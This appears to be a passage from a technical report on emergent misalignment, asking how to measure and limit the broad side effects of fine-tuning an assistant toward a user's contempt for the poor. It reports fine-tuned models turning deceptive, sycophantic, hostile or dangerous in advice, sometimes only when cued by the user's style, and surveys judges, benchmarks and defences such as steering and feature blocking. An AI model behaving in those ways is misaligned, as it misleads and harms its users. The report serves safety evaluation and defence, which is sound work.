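A forecast based on drift alone, which ignored the trait being trained, had a correlation of 0.58 with the side effects of a new fine-tuning run. A forecast based on the changes after neutral training had a correlation of only 0.34. Examples that express any strong trait may change a model more than bland ones do. A useful fourth baseline would therefore be a copy tuned in the same way toward a harmless value, such as a love of concrete parking garages. If that copy also shows less care for its user, contempt is probably not the cause.

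The change harms the user whatever caused it, so the developer should decide whether the assistant is safe to release by comparing it with the original model. The tuned copies help explain what caused the change.

The prompted model's side effects tend to resemble those of fine-tuning, so subtracting them would hide part of what the developer is looking for. The prompted model instead helps the developer choose between prompting and fine-tuning. If it is as contemptuous as the fine-tuned model but gives fewer bad answers on other subjects, the developer has a good reason to use the prompt.

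### Checking that the tuning worked

A model that learned nothing from its training will show no side effects from it. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B appeared almost immune to emergent misalignment, with an average change of 0.001. But two datasets meant to teach sycophancy and making things up barely changed those behaviors either (−0.001 and 0.000). The researchers suggest that their adapters couldn't reach an important part of this model's unusual design. Gemma-4-31B had the second-smallest average change, at 0.079, and also showed little of either behavior.

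These checks used only 71 and 23 questions, all on subjects absent from the training data. The models might therefore have learned the bad behavior but show it only on the training subjects, as a developer would hope, or they might not have learned it at all. To find out which, the developer should first ask new questions about poverty. If the assistant isn't contemptuous in those answers, its good answers about headaches can't show whether contempt spreads.

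### Questions outside the user's value

The developer should sort the questions before seeing any answers, so that the results can't influence which ones count.

| Questions | Example | What counts as spread |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions about poverty | What to think of the new shelter | Nothing, because the user wanted contempt |
| Practical questions about poverty | What the law requires before evicting a tenant on benefits | False or dangerous advice |
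| Opinions about other people | What to think of immigrants | Contempt the user didn't ask for |
| Unrelated tasks | Treating a headache, summarizing a contract | Anything that harms or misleads the user |

To keep the training subject out of the test, Domingues and colleagues sorted 3,202 test questions into 15 categories, such as health, law and politics. For each fine-tuned model, they removed every question on a subject that appeared in the training data, even if only one training example concerned it. They also left a behavior out of the average if the data directly taught it.

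That rule would not work for the contemptuous user. It never removes the questions about stereotypes, because they have no subject in this scheme, and 80 of the 400 concern rich and poor people. Each describes an ambiguous situation and asks, in effect, which person has some trait, when the only fair answer is that nobody can tell. An assistant tuned to despise the poor would presumably blame the poor person, and the benchmark would count this as spread. The developer would have to remove those 80 questions by hand.

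Removing too much is also a risk. If damage is greatest near the training data, a test limited to distant topics will miss the worst of it. The practical questions about poverty cover topics near the training data, as long as the grader judges only whether the advice is true and safe.

### Scoring the answers

Most studies have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 on coherence and alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum meant to exclude gibberish.

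Small changes to this rule can greatly change the measured misalignment rate. Gupta and colleagues regraded answers from a model trained on bad legal advice and found a rate of 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned. The judge evidently gave exactly 30 to about 15% of the answers. When they instead averaged all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, the rate was 32.7% under either rule.

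Studies also differ in how they treat incoherent answers. Liu and colleagues keep them in the total and count them as not misaligned, while Gupta and colleagues leave them out. The 5.9% misalignment rate that Gupta's team reported for unpopular tastes would have been 4.5% if they had kept the incoherent answers in the total. A model can lower its rate by becoming incoherent if those answers are counted as not misaligned, but leaving them out means the rate describes only the remaining answers, which may be unusual. The developer should therefore report the share of incoherent answers separately. That share rose by about 27 percentage points in one model and 23 in another in the experiments by Domingues and colleagues.

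A model can also give a wrong dose because it has lost knowledge rather than because it is misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore gave each model three tests of ability and flagged cases where ability fell by more than five points while misalignment rose. Ministral-3-14B, the most misaligned model, lost 6.7 points on average, so some of its apparent misalignment may be due to lost ability. Across all their runs, though, lost ability was only weakly related to misalignment.

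### Errors by the judge

Liu and colleagues had people label 320 answers without knowing which prompts had produced them. The judge model caught 85.1% of the answers that people called misaligned and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. A developer can correct a measured rate for both kinds of error:

true rate ≈ (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate)

A measured rate of 3% becomes (3 − 1.1) / (85.1 − 1.1), or about 2.3%. A measured rate of 1.1% could be entirely false alarms, so at low rates a person has to read every flagged answer.

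The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors as often on the new answers as it did in this sample. That may be wrong, because all the false alarms in the sample came from prompts meant to cause misalignment. In a second audit of 80 answers, which included borderline cases, a person confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged and found 20 more that it had missed.

Using two judges helps less than one might expect, because two models can make the same mistake. Domingues and colleagues used judges from OpenAI and Meta and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with each other at 0.80, but with a human grader at only about 0.6, and about 0.4 on deception. Part of the gap arose because the person graded harder answers than average.

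A single alignment score is a poor choice for a value-tuned assistant. If the assistant recommends the right dose but sneers at people who can't afford a doctor, the judge might give the response a low score for the sneer. The developer should ask separately whether the advice is safe, whether it is honest, and whether it expresses contempt.

### Different problems behind the same rate

Domingues and colleagues published their benchmark, called EMERGE, in November 2026. It replaces the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviors: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, making things up, and sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 tuned models. For each behavior, they calculated:

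change = (rate after tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a behavior rises from 10% to 28% of answers, the change is 0.18 / 0.9, or 0.2. The table shows the average over all 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
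| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

The researchers also asked the tuned models the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment. The answers were a good indicator of how much a model had changed overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a much worse indicator of the ways in which it had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of tuned models with identical misalignment rates, the largest difference on any one behavior was typically 0.28, compared with about 0.07 from chance alone. Models trained on wrong mathematics gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions on average, but their deception score had risen by 0.31.

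The eight questions were worst at predicting deception, the behavior that matters most for the contract summary. Two assistants with the same rate on those questions could pose very different risks to the contemptuous user if one has become abusive and the other has started to mislead people.

The deception results call for some caution. Gemma-4-31B's score of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of only about 12 percentage points from a starting rate of 70%, because the formula magnifies changes in behaviors that were already common. The deception questions also come from a test called MASK, and Gupta and colleagues object that its role-play scenarios blur the line between deceiving someone and following instructions. Asking the assistant to summarize real contracts would test more directly whether it misleads its own user.

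Most of the variation between the tuned models came from a tendency for all eight behavior scores to rise together. A single rate is therefore a reasonable first check, but a low rate doesn't rule out a serious problem with one behavior.

### Differences between models and training runs

A result for one tuned model may not hold for another, even with the same data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Two became misaligned in both training runs, three in only one of two, and six in neither. They tested the twelfth only once. They also repeated the original GPT-4o experiment and found a misalignment rate of 7.5% on the eight questions, compared with the 20% that Betley and colleagues had reported.

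Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the EMERGE study has 70 billion.

The length of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that copy had learned 93% of the coding task on average. They conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long.

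Training on bad medical advice gave a less reassuring result. All 12 models became misaligned, and on average the last safe copy had made only 39% of the eventual improvement in fitting the training data. No model reached 90% before becoming misaligned. Tuning a model toward contempt for the poor is probably closer to this case, because such contempt, like bad medical advice, is close to what the test measures.

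In this study, "safe" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With 720 answers per copy, they could have missed a small one. Some misalignment was also hidden until they used system prompts that encouraged bad behavior. With those prompts, 43% to 48% of answers from an early copy of Qwen3-235B were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for one trained on secure code. An early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did better.

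A developer should test the exact adapter that the user will receive. If the developer keeps training the adapter on new conversations, earlier test results no longer apply. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

### Zero misaligned answers in 800

Suppose the developer asks the contemptuous assistant eight unrelated questions 100 times each. A person reads the flagged answers, and none turns out to be misaligned. If the true misalignment rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

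*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/800) ≈ 0.0037

The developer can be fairly confident that the rate of misaligned answers is below about 0.4%. If the judge misses 15% of them, the bound rises only slightly. But at this limit, an assistant that answers ten questions a day would still give its user about 14 misaligned answers a year.

The answers are not independent, however, because they come from only eight questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, training on insecure code instead of secure code lowered the alignment score by 32 points on the question about the model's wish, but by only 2 on the question about the unhappy wife. Collecting more answers about the wife would have revealed little about the effect on the wish question.

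Survey researchers handle this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number of answers per question, and *r* measures, from 0 to 1, how much more alike answers to the same question are than answers to different questions.

| Test with no misaligned answers | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
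| 800 independent answers | 800 | 0.4% |
| 8 questions, 100 answers each, *r* = 0.1 | 73 | 4% |
| 8 questions, 100 answers each, *r* = 1 | 8 | 31% |

In the last row, each question always gives the same result, so the developer effectively has only eight observations. The developer can't tell which row is right from a test with no misaligned answers, because estimating *r* requires differences between questions.

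It is better to ask 800 different questions once each, and they should differ in substance as well as wording. In one analysis, Liu and colleagues took the 35 questions least related to their harmful advice, grouped similar questions into 16 families, and gave each family equal weight. Even then, the bound applies only to the kinds of questions in the test.

Comparing the assistant with a baseline takes more answers. If the neutral copy gives misaligned answers 1% of the time and the contemptuous one 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

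### Questions in the user's own voice

All 800 questions could miss conditional misalignment if a tester wrote them in a neutral style, because the contemptuous user's messages are much more like the training data than neutral questions are. A tester who finds no misalignment with neutral questions therefore can't put an upper limit on its rate in that user's conversations.

The developer should therefore write each question in two versions, one in plain language and one in the user's vocabulary. For example, the first might simply ask what to take for a headache, while the second asks the same thing after a typical complaint, perhaps copied from a message kept out of the training data. If the assistant normally sees the user's profile and chat history, the test should include them. If none of the answers to 400 questions in a given style are misaligned, the upper bound on the rate of misaligned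 answers for that style is about 0.7%, assuming the answers are independent.

The baseline models need the same prompts, since an angry message might also change how the original model answers. Some of the complaints should be about other subjects, such as late trains. If the advice gets worse only after complaints about the shelter, the topic triggers the change, but if it gets worse after any complaint, the user's manner is enough to trigger it. The user wanted sneers about the shelter, so the grader should consider only the advice that follows them.

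### The cost for a million adapters

Testing one assistant this way is cheap. If the judge grades each of the 800 answers twice, once for coherence and once for alignment, and reads 625 tokens each time, it reads one million tokens in total. Domingues and colleagues list a price of $0.20 per million input tokens for GPT-4.1 mini, one of their judges. At that price, grading would cost about 20 cents per adapter, or $200,000 for a million adapters.

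Generating the answers costs extra. At 300 tokens per answer, a million adapters would produce 240 billion tokens, adding $240,000 for every dollar charged per million tokens. Running all of EMERGE, with ten answers to each of its 3,202 questions, would raise the grading cost with this judge to about $8 per adapter, or $8 million for a million adapters. The company can test the original model once for everyone, and users with similar training data can share a neutral copy.

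Having people check the flagged answers is a bigger obstacle. If the judge wrongly flags 1.1% of the answers, even a perfectly safe adapter would produce about nine false alarms. At one minute each, checking these for a million adapters would take almost 150,000 hours. The test would also miss some misaligned adapters. If every adapter had a true misalignment rate of 0.37%, about 50,000 of them would still show no misalignment in 800 independent answers.

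The company could instead test a random sample of adapters. If it tested 3,000 and found them all safe, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe adapters would be 0.1%, which still allows for 1,000 unsafe adapters in a million. The unsafe ones would probably include many of the adapters tuned toward objectionable values, and a random sample would contain few of those.

It makes more sense to test every adapter tuned toward an objectionable value, any other adapter whose internal activations have moved toward a hostile trait, and a sample of the rest. If 1% of users wanted objectionable values, the company would have 10,000 adapters to test in full. Grading would cost about $2,000, and reading the false alarms would take about 1,500 hours. If the company retrained those adapters every month, it would have to repeat this work each time.

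## Reducing the spread during and after training

A developer who trains a user's contempt into a model's weights can still try to keep it from making the model broadly misaligned. Researchers have tried to limit emergent misalignment during fine-tuning, to repair a model afterwards, and to prepare a model beforehand so that harmful training changes it less. For the user who despises the poor, each method would also have to preserve the contempt, because removing it would give them back the ordinary assistant they complained about.

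The experiments used bad advice, insecure code or traits such as sycophancy rather than contempt. The best guide to how much contempt would remain after using a method is therefore how much of the trained behavior remained in those experiments.

### Penalizing drift from the original model

Fine-tuning normally minimizes the training loss, and the developer can add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

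total loss = training loss + *λ* × KL(tuned model ‖ original model)

As in training against a reward model, the KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the original, and a larger *λ* keeps the two closer.

The effect depends on which prompts the developer uses to calculate the penalty. If the prompts are unrelated to the training data, such as questions about headaches and contracts, the model's answers about poverty can still change. Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to make models misaligned in one field only. However, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. A company that updates a user's adapter every month would have to apply the penalty each time.

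Kaczér and colleagues calculated the penalty on the training examples themselves. This needs no extra data, but it discourages change where the user wants it. In one test, models had to learn arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached at most 1%. The penalty did no harm when the task was answering questions in Faroese, so it seems to interfere most when the new behavior contradicts the old. Contempt contradicts an assistant's usual behavior in a similar way.

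### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering uses a persona vector in an unexpected way. While the model trains, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, to its activations at one layer:

*h* ← *h* + *α* × *v*

*h* is the activations, *v* the persona vector and *α* the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's activation along the evil vector starts at 1, but the model would predict the bad examples best at 6. Ordinary training changes the weights to supply the missing 5. If the developer supplies the 5 during training, the weights need little change, and the activation returns to about 1 afterwards. Inoculation prompting uses the same idea but supplies the trait through an instruction.

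Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how completely preventative steering suppresses a trained trait. They fine-tuned three open models to be sycophantic or to make things up, while adding the vector for the same trait. Without steering, the tuned models scored 89% to 100% for the trained trait. Much of the trait remained even at the highest steering strength, with scores of 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for making things up.

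The steering also unintentionally changed how often the models refused requests. Steering against making things up reduced the largest model's compliance with one set of harmful requests from 91% to 6%. Much of this drop may only have reversed damage that the training data had done to the model's refusals. On a different test, steering against sycophancy raised the same model's compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities would have missed both changes. Each result comes from a single run.

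### Defenses compared

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defenses on the same data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked the eight standard questions, each in three formats, and 30 new questions from the training field. The table shows averages across the four fields.

| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training field |
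|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen for contrast | 1.0% | 36.3% |

For this purpose, a good defense has a low figure in the middle column and a high one in the last. The KL penalty and preventative steering nearly stopped the spread but also weakened the trained behavior. The average for preventative steering combines very different results across fields. It left insecure code almost unchanged (51.3% against 51.6%) but cut bad legal advice from 22.7% to 3.9%. Contempt is probably more like the legal advice, since both are ordinary prose rather than code.

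The best result came from mixing in ordinary examples that a misaligned model would be unlikely to produce. To choose them, the researchers took harmless questions and answers from a general collection and calculated the loss on each answer in the original model and in several deliberately misaligned models. They scored each answer by dividing the increase in loss by the original model's loss, and preferred answers with high scores. An answer with a loss of 1.0 in the original and 1.5 in the misaligned models would score about 0.5. They also dropped refusals, which had made the tuned models less coherent. The misaligned models used for scoring had never trained on the field under test, so a developer could choose the examples before seeing a user's data.

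Adding good examples seems to work better than deleting the worst bad ones. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of bad career advice that contributed most to misalignment, the rate fell only from 45% to 40%.

Even with the selected examples, about 1% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.1% in the original model, so no defense fully prevented the spread while keeping the trained behavior. The remaining risk may be larger than 1%, because the researchers asked the general questions without any cue from the training data, and mixing in ordinary data can hide misalignment until such a cue appears. For the contemptuous user, the developer would also have to keep kind answers about poverty out of the added examples, since they would weaken the contempt the user asked for.

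The choice is different if the company trains the assistant by reinforcement learning on the user's ratings. In a small test on mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With an evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. Mixing in ordinary examples did no harm. In this kind of training the model learns from its own answers, and a model steered toward evil probably produces few worth rewarding.

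### Blocking features and removing directions

A developer can also act on the internal features that carry the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice. They kept a small set of features that caused misalignment when they steered the original model and reduced it when they steered the tuned one the other way. Then they fine-tuned the original again with an added penalty:

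total loss = training loss + *λ* × (growth in the selected features)²

The penalty applies only when a feature moves past its original-model level in the harmful direction. If a feature starts at 2, a rise to 5 adds a penalty of 9, and a fall to 1 adds none. Features found with financial advice also worked for other kinds of training data. Across six kinds, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, while the trained behavior weakened by only about 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

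With much longer training, however, misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence that the model had come to rely on features or layers that the penalty didn't cover.

Concept ablation closes more of those routes. It removes chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model can't use them to fit the examples. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran identical answers through the model after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. For each of four fields, Nadaf kept four directions from the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The directions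 from different fields overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

Removing these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without any training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. This result comes from one model and may depend on which directions the developer removes. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still learned the narrow task after concept ablation.

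The two methods may involve a trade-off between preventing the spread and letting the model learn the requested behavior. Penalizing a few features at one layer leaves the model other ways to learn the behavior, but with enough training it can become misaligned again through them. Removing a whole set of directions at several layers prevents the spread but may also stop the model from learning the behavior.

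### When contempt and malice share a direction

This trade-off is probably worse for contempt than for bad advice. A model can learn to give wrong financial advice by getting facts wrong, without taking on a hostile character. Contempt for the poor is itself hostile, and the feature most strongly linked to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o activates on ugly talk about other people. If the requested value and the unwanted spread use the same internal direction, a method that blocks the direction can't stop the spread without also suppressing the requested value.

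The developer can estimate the overlap before training. One persona vector would come from answers that do and don't express contempt for the poor, and another from answers that do and don't show general malice. Removing the malice direction from the contempt vector leaves this share of its length:

share left = √(1 − *s*²)

where *s* is the cosine similarity between the two. At a similarity of 0.3, about 95% of the contempt vector remains, and at 0.9 about 44%. The length doesn't say which part survives, though. What remains might represent the subject of poverty without the scorn.

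A developer can reduce the conflict by blocking traits the user didn't request. The contemptuous user wants the model to scorn other people, but doesn't want it to lie to them or be careless with them. Hunter and colleagues found that honesty and spitefulness belong to different groups of traits, so penalizing features associated with deceiving the user might protect the contract summary without reducing the contempt much. Care for the user is harder to protect because it tends to fall as spitefulness rises, so preserving it may also reduce the contempt. No study has tried either approach on a model tuned toward contempt.

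### Re-aligning a finished model

If tests find misalignment after training, the developer can train the model further on good answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how OpenAI researchers did this with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They used fewer than 200 good examples. Training on secure code lowered the misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, every kind of bad behavior declined, but some had not returned to their original level after more training.

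The model repaired with health advice was more likely than the other repaired model to keep writing insecure code. The researchers suggest that training in another field mainly suppresses the spread, while training in the same field reverses what the model first learned. That difference would suit the contemptuous user, because careful answers about medicine and contracts might remove the hostility on those subjects but leave the scorn for the poor, whereas kind answers about homelessness would probably remove both.

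This kind of repair may not last. In *An Emergent Mirage*, when the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad answers, training a repaired model on bad examples misaligned it again. A developer who keeps training an assistant on its user's contemptuous conversations should therefore expect to repeat the repair, using good answers that match the user's data in length.

Removing the unwanted directions from the model's weights after training looks less promising. Nadaf tried three ways of doing this, and the tendency toward misalignment remained after each.

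### Steering toward honesty

Corrective steering adjusts the model's activations each time it answers, without changing the tuned weights. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, looked for an honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and the affected person asked about it. The system prompt told the model either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. Leaving out something the person needed to know counted as dishonest, so the direction is relevant to a contract summary that omits a costly clause.

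Adding a fixed amount of honesty to every word damaged the model's abilities and made long conversations repetitive. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier to find the boundary between honest and dishonest activations, and corrected only those on the wrong side. One version reflects them across the boundary:

*h* ← *h* + 2(*m* − *p*)*v*, if *p* < *m*

Here *v* is the honesty direction, *p* is how far the activation lies along it, and *m* is the boundary. If *m* is 10, a *p* of 7 becomes 13, 9 becomes 11, and 12 stays the same.

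When the model had a system prompt to deceive, steering raised its honesty score to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method, and its answers stayed coherent. The same steering direction, taken from the original model, also restored honesty in a model that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned.

Steering a model toward honesty should interfere less with contempt than steering it against malice would, because a person can sneer at the poor and still report a contract accurately. Herbster and colleagues found that steering a dismissive model toward compassion worked about as well, but compassion would oppose what the contemptuous user asked for. The developer would still have to test an honest assistant's advice for safety, because it may sincerely recommend a reckless treatment for a headache.

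### Training good traits first

A developer might avoid some of these repairs by starting from a model that resists harmful training. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI described such a model in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in fields such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of a reinforcement learning run. The researchers then fine-tuned both the resulting model and a model that had received no reinforcement learning on bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

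| Test | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| General health questions | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Professional health questions | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment questions | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Other alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The prepared model still learned much of the bad medical behavior, but far less of it spread. This is close to what value personalization needs. However, the other model had no reinforcement learning at all, so the comparison can't show that the beneficial traits were responsible. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that long ordinary reinforcement learning might give similar protection.

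Their prompting test compared the prepared model more fairly, against a model that had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. A system prompt asking for bad medical guidance lowered the comparison model's average score by 0.25 and the prepared model's by 0.12, while both responded equally well to a prompt asking for careful guidance. If this resistance extends to prompts asking for contempt, the prepared model would be harder for the user to personalize with a prompt, although it might be safer once personalized.

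An earlier attempt at preparation did not produce this resistance. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's pretraining text was invented documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations. Before any assistant training, this model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model without the documents. But all the models became broadly misaligned after they were trained as assistants and then fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and no version of the pretraining text consistently helped. For example, the model with the invented documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

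Both findings can hold because a model's usual behavior differs from its resistance to change. In the earlier invented example of the persona selection model, one flawed answer raised a malicious character's weight from 1% to about 83%. If better pretraining had cut the starting weight to 0.1%, the first flawed answer would raise it to 33% and the second to 99.6%. A better starting point delays the change only briefly when all the training examples favor the malicious character. Reinforcement learning may also make good behavior harder to dislodge, because it repeatedly rewards the model's own good answers across many situations. Tice and colleagues' models never received reinforcement learning.

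This explanation is untested, and the studies also differ in model size, training data and comparisons. A developer choosing a model to personalize can measure resistance directly by fine-tuning each candidate on the same small set of bad advice and comparing how far the misalignment spreads. The developer should then discard the test models and build the user's assistant from a clean copy.
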